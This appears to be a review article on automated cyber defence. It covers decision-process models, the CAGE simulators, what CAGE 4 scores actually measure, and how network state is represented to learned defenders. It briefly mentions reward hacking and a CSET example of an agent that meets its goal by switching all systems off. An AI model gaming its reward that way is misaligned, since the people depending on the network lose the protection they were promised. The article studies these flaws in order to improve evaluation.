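# Foundation models in automated cyber defence: learning to respond, using threat intelligence and representing the network

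## What is automated cyber defence, and what would a foundation model do in it?

Automated cyber defence is software that chooses and carries out responses to attacks on computer networks, such as disconnecting a laptop or restoring a server from a clean copy. Most security software leaves these decisions to a person. An intrusion detector, for example, raises an alert, and someone decides what to do about it. Researchers have worked on automating the response since about 2000, mostly with programs that learn by trial and error in simulated networks. More recently, some have proposed using foundation models, the large pretrained models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of the work.

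Definitions of automated cyber defence vary a little. In their review *Automated Cyber Defence*, Vyas, Hannay and colleagues (2023) reserve the term for agents that make a sequence of decisions to stop an attack. This excludes intrusion detection, which involves no response. They contrast these agents with current security automation, which they consider hard-coded and easy for attackers to get past. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology developed a definition with the Alan Turing Institute that covers hardening, detection, response and recovery "without direct human tasking". Under this definition, people still design, test and audit the system, and it can act only within the organisation's own network. Many authors use "autonomous cyber defence" to mean the same thing.

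### One intrusion from start to finish

As early as May 2025, a Nevada state employee downloaded malicious software by mistake. The state discovered in August that it was under a ransomware attack, in which attackers lock an organisation's files and demand payment for the key. According to Newsday, residents could not get driver's licences, employers could not run background checks on new hires, and the recovery cost at least $1.5 million. In the official announcement, *Nevada completes 28-day recovery from statewide cyber incident*, Meny (2025) credited incident playbooks written beforehand for the 28-day recovery and said the state paid no ransom.

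The download gives the attacker a first foothold. The people who might notice it work in a security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's network and handle incidents. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis from KTH in Stockholm, describes how software collects telemetry (the logs, alerts and traffic records a network produces) in one place and human operators judge how serious each incident is. Much of what they see is noise. On Hammar's test network, the number of alerts differed clearly between normal operation and an attack, but there were many false alerts during normal operation too, and the count rose and fell with ordinary customer traffic, so a busy period can look like an attack.

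An intruder rarely gains much from one employee's computer alone. They use it to explore the network, collect passwords and break into other machines from the inside, which is called lateral movement. A security team that spots this can isolate a machine, block an address, or divide the network into segments that the intruder cannot move between, as Sony's defenders did after the 2014 attack on the company. The team can also redirect the intruder to a honeypot, a decoy machine with nothing of value on it, and watch what they do.

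In the last stage, the attacker does damage by locking files, stealing data or taking services down. Operators usually respond by shutting down the affected systems, as many did during the WannaCry ransomware outbreak of 2017, and then rebuilding them.

Security teams use MITRE ATT&CK to describe what an intruder does at each stage. It is a public catalogue of attacker tactics (goals such as gaining entry or moving laterally) and the techniques used to achieve each one. Threat reports cite its entries, and simulator builders draw their attackers' moves from it.

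A playbook is a prewritten set of response steps for a known kind of incident. The steps for ransomware might be to disconnect the machine, disable the user's account, preserve evidence and check the backups. Rule-based tools can run such steps automatically when a preset condition is met. Hammar objects that experts must write and maintain every rule, which is slow and error-prone, and that fixed rules do not adjust when the attacker does something new. According to Hammar, detection now uses statistical methods, while response remains largely manual.

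A playbook leaves open when to act and which action to take, and defenders must decide both without being sure there is an attack at all. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, describe the standard dilemma. Isolating a compromised machine at once reduces the risk but alerts the intruder that they have been detected. Letting the intruder continue in a controlled setting reveals their methods and aims but leaves them inside. Li and Zhu would have software settle routine cases and pass ambiguous or high-impact ones, such as a suspected break-in on a mission-critical system, to a person.

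The argument for automating the decision is speed. CSET's example is HermeticWiper, the program Russia used to disable Ukrainian computers on the eve of the 2022 invasion. Engineers analysed it and published signatures for recognising it within hours, but the response was slower, and the program was still disabling machines at least a month later.

### The defender's choice as a decision process

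Researchers usually describe this problem as a partially observable decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step without seeing the true state. All fifteen defence papers that Vyas and colleagues compared used either this model or the simpler version in which the state is fully observed. The partially observable model has the following parts.

- The **state** *s* is the true condition of the network, which the defender cannot see directly.
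- An **observation** *o* is what the defender does see, such as an alert. The model gives the probability of each observation in each state.
- An **action** *a* is something the defender can do. The function *f*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) gives the probability that the next state is *s′*.
- The **reward** *r*(*s*, *a*) is a number that scores each step. Costs count as negative rewards.
- The **discount factor** *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

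A policy *π* is the rule that maps what the defender has observed so far to an action. The best policy is the one with the highest expected discounted return:

*J*(*π*) = E( *r*(*s*₁, *a*₁) + *γ r*(*s*₂, *a*₂) + *γ*² *r*(*s*₃, *a*₃) + … )

Suppose a defender watches one workstation next to an important server and can isolate the workstation, place a decoy beside it, or do nothing. The numbers here are invented. The workstation is either clean or controlled by an intruder. Isolating it carries a penalty of 5, because somebody cannot work, while a decoy carries a penalty of 2 and doing nothing carries none. If an intruder is present, the chance of losing the server at the next step is 40% when the defender does nothing, 10% with a decoy and zero after isolation. Losing the server carries a penalty of 100. The example has only two steps, so with *γ* at 0.9, losing the server at the second step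 counts as 90.

The defender starts out believing that there is a 5% chance of an intruder. A compromised workstation triggers an alert half the time and a clean one 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a first alert raises the 5% to 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.095), about 21%. A second, independent alert raises it to 57%. These probabilities are the defender's belief, and the best action depends on nothing else:

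| Evidence so far | Chance of an intruder | Return: do nothing | Return: decoy | Return: isolate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert yet | 5% | **−1.8** | −2.5 | −5.0 |
| One alert | 21% | −7.5 | **−3.9** | −5.0 |
| Two alerts | 57% | −20.5 | −7.1 | **−5.0** |

The right policy has two thresholds. It does nothing below about 7%, isolates above about 33%, and uses the decoy in between. Hammar proved that the best strategies in several realistic versions of the problem also have a threshold form, which greatly reduces the computation needed to find them. The decoy would also do better than it does in the table if there were more steps ahead, because an intruder who touches it sets off an alert that ordinary users seldom would.

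How well a defender does in simulation depends on the assumed numbers, especially the detection rates. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2024), Oesch, Austria and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory examined a popular simulator that by default reported every attacker action to the defender. They substituted rates they thought realistic, such as a 50% chance of noticing a new user account and 5% for a new login session, and found that the rates strongly affected the trained defender's performance.

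The reward is just as easy to get wrong. If isolating a workstation carries no penalty in the example, the best policy is to isolate every workstation from the first minute. More generally, CSET notes that an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off all systems can achieve it by switching them all off.

The best policy for defending one workstation can be worked out on a pocket calculator, but exact methods become impractical long before a network is as large as a real company's. Thirteen computers with three possible conditions each have about 1.6 million joint states. Reinforcement learning instead finds a policy by trial and error. The program plays through many simulated intrusions, and after each batch it adjusts its policy to make actions that led to high returns more likely. Oesch and colleagues estimate that this takes thousands to millions of rounds, each starting from a reset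 network, which rules out learning on a live one. Hammar adds that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, is not guaranteed to find the best policy and often fails to settle on one when the attacker adapts too.

Hammar traces the approach to four papers published in 2000, 2005, 2008 and 2009. It then stayed marginal for a long time. In 2016, the year a reinforcement-learning program beat the world's best human players at Go, the US defence research agency DARPA held a contest between fully automatic hacking and defending systems, and almost none of them used machine learning. As late as 2020, according to CSET, an undergraduate thesis was among the most advanced tools of this kind available online. Between 2021 and 2023, the defence research bodies of Australia, the United States, Canada and Britain, along with Microsoft, built training simulators, and public competitions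 followed. In 2024, Oesch and colleagues wrote that nobody was yet using such agents in practice.

### What a foundation model is

The policies from this line of work are tiny. The program that won the second of those competitions had 20,938 adjustable numbers, or parameters, across all its neural networks, while GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. The difference in training data matters at least as much. The small policy encountered attackers only in the simulator it trained in, and it has never processed a threat report, a software manual or a list of known vulnerabilities.

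A foundation model is a large model pretrained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. It learns to predict the next item in a sequence, typically text broken into short pieces called tokens, so pretraining usually needs no human labels. To generate output, the model draws each token *y*ₜ from a probability distribution that depends on the input *x* and the earlier outputs *y*₁ to *y*ₜ₋₁. Most foundation models use attention, a mechanism that computes how strongly each token relates to every other, so a word near the end of a long document can depend on one near the start. A language model is a foundation model trained mainly on text.

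Two common ways to adapt a pretrained model to a specific task are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, such as a few thousand alerts with the correct response to each, which changes its parameters. Prompting puts instructions, and perhaps a few worked examples, in the model's input and leaves its parameters unchanged. A frozen model is one that gets no further training on the task.

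Much of what a human analyst knows exists as text. A foundation model already trained on some of that text might need far fewer simulated intrusions in training, or cope better with an attack that no simulator contained. Whether it does has to be tested separately for each of the several places in a defence system where such a model could be used.

### Li and Zhu's design

*Symbiotic Game and Foundation Models for Cyber Deception Operations* (Li and Zhu, 2024) gives the fullest early account of those places. The chapter predates Li and Zhu's work on the isolate-or-watch dilemma. It covers deception, the use of decoys and false information against intruders, but the design would suit other responses as well.

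Li and Zhu start from game theory, which treats attacker and defender as two players who each respond to the other. The usual method is to compute an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. They think this works for long-range questions such as how to divide a security budget, where a rough answer will do. They think it fails during an intrusion, because the defender does not know the attacker's options or aims, the two sides interact for only a few rounds, and the game itself can change halfway through, for example when somebody publishes a new vulnerability. The defender then needs a way to guess, act and revise quickly.

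So they split the work into two time scales. On the fast time scale, the defender forms a conjecture about the attacker's tactics and policy at each step and updates its own policy accordingly. On the slow time scale, it tracks the context, which summarises the current mission, the condition of the network and the kind of attack under way. Each context has a knowledge set, which contains the rules of engagement, the limits on what the defender may change, the conjectures it may consider and the patterns it may follow when updating its policy. In this scheme, foundation models learn the policy, assimilate knowledge, form conjectures and represent context.

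Seven models share these roles, and an example from the same chapter helps show how. Li and Zhu print a record of eight packets of network traffic. An attacker connects to a server and tries a known exploit, but the owner has already patched that hole, and the server resets the connection. The attacker connects again, apparently by another route, and successfully sends data to a machine outside the network. Li and Zhu use the record to show how attackers adapt. They do not run it through their seven models, but they describe each model's job specifically enough that one could.

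On the fast scale, the failed exploit is the first evidence. Model 1 conjectures that the attacker may give up, repeat the same exploit, or look for a different vulnerability. Model 2 adapts the defence, perhaps with a decoy service that appears unpatched or with tighter limits on outgoing traffic. Model 5 keeps the conjectures and the defence consistent. The second connection rules out "gave up", so the policy based on that conjecture must be dropped too. All this must happen quickly, because the theft begins two packets after the attacker reconnects.

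On the slow scale, the models work out what the patch has changed. Model 3 reads patch records, monitoring data and new vulnerability notices, and identifies the new context, a patched server with a persistent attacker still outside it. Model 6 passes this context to the fast loop, where conjectures formed before the patch are now out of date. Model 4 holds the defender's knowledge in symbolic form, as explicit rules and constraints. It selects those that apply, and for an unfamiliar context it can adapt rules from a similar one. Model 7 supplies the working rules for this context, for example that the defender may cut the server's outgoing connections but may not take it offline during office hours. The chapter's main text says that model 3 reads the incoming data, but one figure caption gives this task to model 5, which would leave model 3 with nothing to do.

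The conjecture role has the firmest basis because it grew out of earlier work that used no foundation model. In Hammar, Li, Stadler and Zhu (2024), *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures*, the defender keeps a list of candidate models of the attacker and the network, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as observations come in, much like the defender in the three-action example. In the long run, the probabilities provably concentrate on the candidates closest to the truth. However, somebody has to write the list, and it may contain nothing resembling the real attacker. Li and Zhu propose replacing the list with a single sequence model that takes in the observations so far and outputs a forecast of the network's next few states, a forecast of the attacker's next few moves, and the defender's own action. Nobody then has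 to imagine every attacker beforehand, but the proof no longer applies, and Li and Zhu offer no comparable one for the new version.

The chapter is a proposal and contains no experiments. It does not build the seven models or compare any of them with a simpler defender. Its central technical premise, which it does not test, is that patterns a model learns in pretraining carry over to security data because sequences of all kinds share them. It also does not show that seven models are needed. One model with a long prompt could in principle do several of the jobs, and the links between models can also fail.

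Li and Zhu rank the scarcity of security data first among the obstacles, and suggest making up for it with expert knowledge and simulated agents. The second obstacle is reliability. Defence systems often protect things that must not fail, so a model that is usually right may not be good enough. Li and Zhu propose adjustable models, feedback from results, and a second model trained to veto recommendations that break a particular site's rules. The third obstacle is time, since current models take a while to produce each token and an intruder can keep moving from machine to machine in the meantime.

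These obstacles affect some of the four roles more than others. Slow inference matters most in the fast loop, where the defender has only a few packets of the traffic record in which to react. Identifying a new context or turning a threat report into rules can take minutes without much harm, and a person has time to check the result. But errors in these slower tasks spread further, because a wrong rule in the knowledge set affects every later fast decision until somebody corrects it.

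## How are automated defenders tested, and what does a score mean?

Nearly all the evidence about automated defenders comes from simulators. A simulator runs an intrusion as a game in discrete steps, and the defender's score is the total reward it collects during the game. Researchers rank defenders, including some language models, by these scores.

### CybORG and the CAGE challenges

The most widely used simulator is CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym. It is used in the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions from the Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. There have been four challenges since August 2021. The third involved a network of drones, and the others ordinary computer networks.

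CAGE 1 and CAGE 2 both have 13 computers in three subnets. According to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), one CAGE 2 subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise hosts and the defender's own machine, and the third has four machines, including the operational server that the attacker is trying to reach. Firewalls force the attacker to break into several machines to get there. At each step the defender receives 52 bits, four per computer, which encode whether anyone has scanned or exploited the computer and what access the attacker has. The defender can examine a computer, kill malicious processes, restore the computer to a clean state, or set up decoy services.

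The attackers are two fixed scripts. B-line starts with the network layout and goes straight to the operational server, while Meander explores one subnet after another. Defenders trained against one script can do badly against the other. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Hicks and colleagues, 2022) describes the program that won CAGE 1, where all rewards are penalties, so a perfect score is zero. The specialist trained against B-line averaged −10.80 against that script but −61.05 against Meander. The winning entry added a trained controller that picks a specialist at each step, and it averaged −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander.

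King, Bowman and Huang (2025) showed in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* that this arrangement can be fragile. They tested one of the top two CAGE 2 entries, from Cardiff University, which also switches between specialists, against attackers that skipped about half their turns. Because the program responded to the slowed Meander with its B-line specialist, its score got worse by as much as 1,982%, even though a slower attacker should be easier to stop.

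TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, released in 2024, is larger and more elaborate. It is set in a fictional military base that supports drone patrols. The base has seven defended zones, and an undefended contractor's zone gives the attacker a permanent foothold. One of the five defenders covers the three headquarters zones, and the other four cover one zone each. Defenders see only their own zones, and some can send each other eight-bit messages. Simulated users work on every machine, occasionally open phishing emails, and sometimes set off false alerts.

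| | CAGE 1 and 2 | CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Computers | 13, in a fixed layout | 32 to 128, redrawn for each episode |
| Defenders | One | Five |
| Attackers | One, following a script | Up to one per zone, choosing by fixed probabilities |
| Time per defensive action | One step | One step to block traffic, two to analyse or place a decoy, three to remove malicious processes, five to restore |
| Length of an episode | 30, 50 or 100 steps | 500 steps |
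| Main penalties | Per step, 0.1 for each user machine and 1 for each server where the attacker has administrator access; 10 for disrupting the operational server; 1 for each restore | Up to 10 each time a user's work fails, a user cannot reach a service, or the attacker disrupts operations |

The CAGE 4 penalties depend on the phase of the mission. The penalty for a user's failed work in an operational zone is normally 1 point, but it rises to 10 while that zone's mission is active. The organisers rank entries by their mean score over 100 episodes.

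Both versions leave out a lot. The attackers never learn from what the defender does. The attacker in CAGE 4 cannot copy data out of the network, so espionage is absent. Restoring a machine takes five steps, only one more than exploiting it.

Cyberwheel is another open simulator, built by the Oak Ridge group whose work on detection rates appeared earlier. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that the group first tried to extend CAGE 2 and ran into six problems, including a network layout it could not reconfigure, inadequate attackers, observations that scaled poorly, and the lack of an emulator, which runs real software on virtual machines. Cyberwheel has both a simulator and an emulator, and it builds the defender's observations from existing detection tools. Users configure its network, which makes it more adaptable than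 CAGE but harder to use for comparing defenders, because teams that configure it differently are scored on different problems.

### KEEP and H-MARL Expert

Two defenders have become the standard points of comparison for CAGE 4. One is KEEP, a graph neural network built by King and colleagues. Its input is a graph whose nodes are computers, files, open ports and subnets. Each of its two layers updates a node using the average of its neighbours, and a small network then scores every action available on every node. The same weights score all the nodes, so KEEP can score actions on a newly added computer without retraining. For CAGE 4, King and colleagues trained five copies, one for each defending agent. KEEP finished fifth of 14 entries with a score of −193.68. It was the best entry with a learned policy, and the four above it used hand-written rules.

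Singh, Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense*, divided the job instead. In their H-MARL Expert, one learned policy investigates computers and another repairs them. A fixed rule chooses the repair policy if there are signs of compromise and the investigation policy otherwise. CAGE 4 reports each alert only once, so they also gave the policies a memory of unresolved alerts. In a simpler defender used to test the inputs, this memory improved the reward by 12%, and adding evidence of malicious files improved it by another 42%. H-MARL Expert scored −129.53, and replacing its fixed rule with a learned one lowered the score to −181.62.

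H-MARL Expert came out after the competition and would have placed third. Other researchers compare their work with KEEP and H-MARL Expert because the code and trained weights for both are public, and none of the four teams that placed above KEEP released theirs.

### What goes into a CAGE 4 score

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran both defenders and read the simulator's code to find out what makes up the scores. They reproduced both published results, then ran each defender on the same 100 episodes while changing one thing at a time.

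| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score, mean of four runs | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| One run on the shared episodes | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Same episodes, without the check for busy agents | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Same episodes, impact-focused attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

For scale, a defender that does nothing scores −6,592.68 against the standard attacker.

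**Discarded actions.** Restoring a computer occupies an agent for five steps. The documentation requires agents to wait until an action finishes before starting another. If an agent issues a new action too early, the simulator discards it without an error message and records that the agent slept. The maintainers intended this behaviour. The challenge's documented observation does not include whether an agent is busy, so a defender that relies on it has to keep track of the time itself. The language model in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) seems to have lost actions this way, as it often ordered an analysis while it was still placing a decoy.

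**The Restore penalty.** The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore an agent orders, including Restores that the simulator discards. The reward tables in the documentation do not list this penalty. KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the penalty for discarded Restores because their code checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched off this check in H-MARL Expert, its score fell by 145.98 points, although it carried out the same actions at every step of all 100 episodes. The score fell because it ordered an average of 145.98 extra Restores per episode, none of which ran. KEEP lost 99.58 points in the same test, almost all from the same penalty.

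Even with the check on, the penalty for Restores makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss and 27.3% of H-MARL Expert's. The two defenders were 50.89 points apart on the shared episodes, and 40.3 of those points came from KEEP restoring computers about twice as often. Most of the gap is therefore not evidence that H-MARL Expert protects the network better.

The penalty can also distort experiments on human supervision. Rice and colleagues added a simulated supervisor that knew which computers were infected and ordered Restores for them. When it sent orders even when agents were busy, H-MARL Expert's score worsened by 24.3 points, which made supervision look harmful. When it waited until agents were idle, the score improved by 3.3 points, which is within the noise.

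KEEP's policy gives each action a probability and then draws one at random. The evaluation script fixes the random seed for the network and the attacker but not for these draws, so running the same defender twice gives two different scores. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation in KEEP's episode scores to the draws and the events that follow from them, and the rest to some networks being harder than others.

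The top two entries on the CAGE 4 leaderboard scored −113.81 and −118.46, a gap of 4.65 points. KEEP's single-episode scores have a standard deviation of about 63 points, so a mean over 100 episodes has a standard error of 63/√100, or about 6.3 points. If the top two entries vary as much as KEEP does, the standard error of the gap between them is √(6.3² + 6.3²), or about 8.9 points, roughly twice the observed gap. Two runs of the same defender would differ by at least 4.65 points roughly 60% of the time, and Rice and colleagues saw two runs of KEEP differ by 14.9 points. To tell the top two entries apart, the organisers would have needed about 1,500 episodes for each. The gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert is more than five standard errors, so that difference is real, whatever accounts for it.

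CAGE 2 handled this better. Its organisers ran 1,000 episodes per condition and published confidence intervals.

Training adds more variation than evaluation does. Rice and colleagues repaired some faults in KEEP's training code, then retrained it from scratch with three different seeds. The three versions scored −316.72, −218.71 and −189.97. The last matches the released version and the first is far worse, so a single trained version is weak evidence of how good a training method is.

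**The choice of attacker.** The leaderboard used one standard attacker. Rice and colleagues wrote another, called Wrecker, by adjusting the standard attacker's probabilities by hand. Wrecker has the same actions but gains full control of machines faster, returns more often to machines it already controls, and spends more of its time there on the two actions that make defenders lose points. When it has just gained full control of a machine, it chooses to disrupt operations 55% of the time, compared with 25% for the standard attacker. H-MARL Expert and KEEP both lost about six times as many points against Wrecker, though H-MARL Expert still did better than KEEP. Neither had trained against Wrecker. Some researchers now design attackers to exploit a learned defender's particular weaknesses, but Wrecker was not tuned in this way.

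### A good score on a compromised network

The CAGE 4 reward mostly measures availability, meaning whether users can do their work. Defenders lose points when a user's work fails, when a user cannot reach a service or connects to a compromised one, and when the attacker disrupts operations. An intruder's presence alone does not lower the score.

The effect is visible in KEEP's results. In the run that scored −187.32, the attacker had an active session on an average of 18.9% of the computers KEEP was defending. A defender could in theory score better while the attacker controlled more machines, as long as the attacker left the important ones alone.

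Singh and colleagues found that a defender can keep more of the network clean and still score worse. They measured the share of computers with no attacker present for four versions of their defender. The version with the highest share, 85%, had the worst score, −255.56, while H-MARL Expert had the best score with a share of 81%. The worst-scoring version let the attacker disrupt critical services 1.93 times per episode, against 0.88 for H-MARL Expert, and 63% of its repairs were to computers that had nothing wrong with them.

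This scoring is defensible for a base whose purpose is to keep drones flying, but poor for an organisation that fears theft or a slow build-up to ransomware. In the Nevada case, about three months may have passed between the download and the discovery. A CAGE 4 defender would have lost almost no points in that time, as long as state employees could keep working. Episodes also have a fixed length, so a defender gains nothing from preventing harm that would come after step 500. Hicks and colleagues warn that short, fixed episodes favour short-term wins, while the most patient attackers may wait months or years before they act.

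The CAGE 2 reward penalises an intruder's presence only lightly. The defender loses 10 points if an intruder holds administrator access on one user machine for all 100 steps, the same as for a single step of disruption on the operational server. Any such reward has to weight different harms against each other, and the defender will learn whatever behaviour those weights favour.

Reporting other measures next to the score helps if they are clearly defined. Rice and colleagues used two definitions to calculate how often KEEP's Restores hit the right target. An attacker was present on the restored computer in 45.6% of Restores. In 71.6%, the computer had an alert that nobody had cleared, but many of those alerts were old or false. Another group had reported 61% for KEEP without defining a correct repair, and the three numbers cannot be compared with one another.

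### From the simulator to a real network

Drawing on a November 2025 workshop with 25 specialists from universities, companies and government, Hicks and colleagues divide the gap between simulators and real networks into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, users and attackers and their real counterparts. The modelling gap comes from turning the situation into a decision problem with fixed observations, actions, time steps and rewards. A perfect copy of a company's network would close the first gap, but a defender trained on it with a badly chosen reward would still learn the wrong behaviour.

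To address the virtualisation gap, they advise starting with a small version of a specific problem and checking its behaviour against real software before scaling up. Simulated attackers should vary and adapt, and simulated users should produce realistic traffic. Without that traffic, a defender may learn to stop attacks by disrupting normal work.

To narrow the modelling gap, they recommend that observations include only what real monitoring tools could supply. Many simulators give the defender "magic" information that no tool can provide reliably, such as a flag that a computer is compromised. They also recommend giving actions realistic durations and blocking actions that are impossible at that moment. Blocking them would have prevented the discarded Restores in CAGE 4. They prefer simple rewards for a few states that clearly matter. More detailed rewards give the defender more ways to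 raise its score without defending the network, which is known as reward hacking.

For evaluation, Hicks and colleagues ask for several training runs with different seeds, and for measures of what happened on the network, such as which computers the attacker reached. Rice and colleagues add a list of what authors should publish with any CAGE 4 score:

- the exact version of the defender
- the seeds and the spread of the scores
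- the scenario and scoring rule
- the attacker
- whether counts of actions include the discarded ones

They checked whether the CAGE 4 leaderboard and four papers from 2026 supplied the first four items, and none supplied all four. Their findings apply only to CAGE 4. CAGE 2 cannot have the same fault because its actions finish in one step, and nobody has yet checked Cyberwheel for this fault.

Researchers rarely try to move a trained defender out of a simulator. The British defence laboratory Dstl supported a set of simulators of increasing realism, partly for this purpose. Researchers trained a defender in one of them, PrimAITE, and transferred it to PalisAIDE, which runs on virtual machines and physical hardware. Hicks and colleagues report some success after a significant engineering effort. *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, a summary of six British research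 projects, also reports a defence at machine speed against a "real" attack on a "real" network (quotation marks in the original). It also says that learned defenders did better than rules written by human experts, whereas the CAGE 4 leaderboard shows the opposite.

King and colleagues identify an obstacle to any transfer from a simulator to a real network. A simulated action like "restore this computer" is a single choice, but on a real network somebody has to turn it into specific commands for specific equipment. Successful demonstrations show that this can be done, but not that the defender that does better in a simulator also does better outside it. To test that, researchers would have to run several defenders in both places and see whether the ranking holds.

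## How is the state of a network described to the model that must defend it?

A defender can receive the same alerts as a list of numbers, a graph, a set of separate records or a few sentences of text. The format affects what a policy can learn from them and whether the policy still works after somebody adds a computer to the network.

An invented network has two office laptops, A and B, and a database server, D. The laptops can connect to each other, and B can connect to D, but a firewall stops A from reaching D. Monitoring software has flagged a malicious process on B and a suspicious connection on D. As in CAGE 4, each host has two alert bits, one for processes and one for connections.

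| Form | The example network | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector with room for four hosts | 0100 0010: process bits for A, B, D and a spare slot, then connection bits in the same order | Who can reach whom. The spare slot also looks exactly like the quiet laptop A |
| Set of entities | Laptop (0, 0), laptop (1, 0), server (0, 1), in any order | Who can reach whom |
| Graph | The same three records, plus the links A–B and B–D | The hosts' names, and the order in which the alerts arrived |
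| Text | "Malicious process on laptop B. Suspicious connection on database server D." | Quiet hosts and links, unless the writer adds them at the cost of a longer input |

Only the graph shows that the connection to D could have come directly from B but not from A, which is a reason to isolate B first.

### Why a fixed vector ties a policy to one network

According to Hicks and colleagues, one vector covering all hosts is the most common design for single defenders. In TTCP's specification of CAGE 4, four of the five defenders receive 92 numbers. One gives the mission phase, 27 describe which subnets the defender is in, has blocked or should block, 32 hold the alert bits for 16 host slots, and 32 hold messages from other defenders. The fifth defender covers three subnets and receives 210 numbers. The bits for absent hosts stay at zero throughout the episode.

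A standard neural network has a separate set of weights for each input number and each possible action. With two features and two actions per host, a model defending 10 hosts needs 20 inputs and 20 outputs. An eleventh host would add two inputs and two outputs for which the model has no weights, so somebody would have to change its design and retrain it.

Spare slots postpone this problem but create another, because the weights for slot 7 are fitted to whichever machine occupied it in training. In another network, slot 7 may hold a different kind of machine with different neighbours. The documentation for CAGE Challenge's *BlueFlatWrapper* therefore calls it critical for learned defenders that each position keep its meaning across runs.

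Symes Thompson, Mavroudis and colleagues (2024), in *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, trained standard policies on networks of 10, 20 and 40 hosts in Yawning Titan, a simple simulator. The policies learned well when the network stayed the same, but struggled when each episode had a new layout with the same number of hosts.

### Sharing weights across hosts

Graph and entity designs apply one small network *f*, with the same weights, to the features *x* of every host and then combine the results. The simplest way is to add them up:

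*z* = *f*(*x*₁) + *f*(*x*₂) + … + *f*(*x*ₙ)

The summary *z* has the same length for 3 hosts as for 3,000. The output needs similar treatment, since a policy with a separate output for every host is tied to one size too. KEEP solves this by scoring the actions on each host with shared weights. Dudman and Bull (2025), in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*, took a different route with TERLA, a set of extensions to an ordinary reinforcement-learning defender. It works in four steps:

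1. Code converts the CAGE 4 vector into a graph of hosts, subnets and the mission phase.
2. Two attention layers update each host using its neighbours, and the results are summed into 70 numbers.
3. The policy picks one of five actions: do nothing, check the least compromised host for malware, or clean, re-image or place a decoy on the most compromised host.
4. A fixed rule finds the host. Hosts with both alert bits set rank as most compromised, then those with only a process alert, then those with only a connection alert. If several tie, the rule takes the first.

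Dudman and Bull trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. They withheld observations from busy agents, so the agents did not learn from the discarded actions described earlier, and rewarded each agent for the health of its own part of the network. They evaluated every defender on the official CAGE 4 reward over 100 episodes.

| Defender | Mean score |
|---|---|
| No defence | −6,650 |
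| PPO with the two training changes but without TERLA | −6,300 |
| Random actions | −5,150 |
| Ordinary PPO, one policy per agent | −2,825 |
| TERLA, one policy per agent | −2,773 |
| TERLA, one policy shared by all five agents | −2,048 |

The agents can share a policy only because TERLA does not depend on network size, and the shared policy probably did best because it learned from all five agents' experience. The gap between ordinary PPO and separate TERLA policies is within the noise. The shared policy leads by about six standard errors, but these cover only variation between episodes. Dudman and Bull report no repeats with different training seeds, and KEEP's score changed by more than 100 points when it was retrained. All the TERLA scores are far below KEEP's −193.68.

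The experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from the graph, because TERLA also cuts the number of actions to five. It also does not test the shared policy on a network larger than those it trained on. TERLA's summary loses information too, since the policy chooses the action but not the host, which a rule selects. If two hosts have the same alerts, the rule picks the first in the list, even if the other is more important.

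Symes Thompson and colleagues kept the choice of host inside the policy. Their defender treats each host as an entity with two features, how vulnerable it is and whether an attacker controls it. A Transformer, a network built from attention layers, lets every host's record influence every other. The policy then computes a query vector *q* for the defender and a key vector *k*ᵢ for each host, and selects host *i* with probability

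*p*(*i*) = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*)

where *d* is the length of the vectors. Adding a host adds one term to the sum and no new weights. A separate part of the policy chooses between restoring the host and reducing its vulnerability.

They trained three such policies, on random networks of 10, 20 and 40 hosts, and tested each on 1,000 new networks of every size. Their score is the share of hosts free of the attacker, which rises with network size even if the attacker holds the same number of machines. Converting the scores into the average number of compromised hosts removes that effect:

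| | Tested on 10 hosts | Tested on 20 hosts | Tested on 40 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 hosts | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Trained on 20 hosts | 0.62 | 0.75 | 1.80 |
| Trained on 40 hosts | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.96 |

Most policies did about as well on an unfamiliar network size as the policy trained on that size. The exception was the 20-host policy, which left nearly twice as many machines compromised on 40 hosts as the 40-host policy did, though the original scores look close (95.5 against 97.6). The 40-host policy also failed badly at least once on 10 hosts, when the attacker held 84% of the network on average.

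The test was easy in that the defender always knew which hosts the attacker controlled and could restore one host per step, while the attacker could take over at most one. Under those conditions, it may hardly matter that the entity set leaves out the connections along which the attacker moves.

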